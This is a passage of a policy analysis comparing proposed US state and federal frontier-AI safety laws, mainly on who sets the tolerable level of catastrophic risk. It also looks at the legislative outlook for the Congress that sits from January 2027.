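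A proposal from mid-November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies work together to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. They would publish the levels within six months, and dedicated examiners would work inside the companies. The proposal is modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, which require stricter containment for more dangerous germs. Such a scale would give developers a common set of requirements, which they now lack. But biosafety levels prescribe equipment and procedures without stating what chance of an escape is tolerable, and an AI scale built the same way would leave the tolerable risk implicit.

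In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. By contrast, Senator Warner's AI Risk Management and Security Act would give a board in the Commerce Department the power to set enforceable standards.

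| Text | Who sets the tolerance | Mandate | Who may change the thresholds | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The developer | Publish a framework and follow it | The legislature, in either direction | Companies' frameworks and the current thresholds stay |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The developer | Publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours | The legislature, in either direction | The same as in California |
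| SB 315 (Illinois) | The developer | Similar duties, with yearly audits from 2028 | The legislature, in either direction | The same as in California |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, after an IVO's opinion if it is very large | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | The Under Secretary, upwards only | No IVO assessments, and emergency orders lapse |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Not stated | Frameworks, incident reports and outside checks | Not stated | States keep their own rules |
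| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Congress, after a period of testing | Take part in federal tests | Congress | Testing ends after seven years |
| Cantwell framework | NIST | "Proportionate" safeguards | NIST would update the standards | Auditors have no federal standard to apply |

### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Bills that have not become law expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would have to reintroduce them. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer were still collecting comments on their outline in late November and will probably introduce a bill in the new Congress. All of these legislators could then add a tolerance to their bills, or at least a method for setting one.

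Democrats will control both houses, which puts Cantwell in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Her framework is now more likely to shape the first Senate bill than it was in October, when Republicans were negotiating without her. Earlier in 2026 she also co-sponsored a narrower bill by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would establish NIST's AI centre in law and have it write voluntary testing standards. Any binding version would still need Republican votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who in September saw no need for new powers.

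The states will not have to wait for that negotiation. The New York and Illinois laws take effect two days before the new Congress begins, and California's legislators are due to have their first recommendations on definitions by the same date. The legislators could then amend SB 53 to ask for advice on a risk tolerance as well. They would not need federal permission unless Congress passes a law that displaces theirs.
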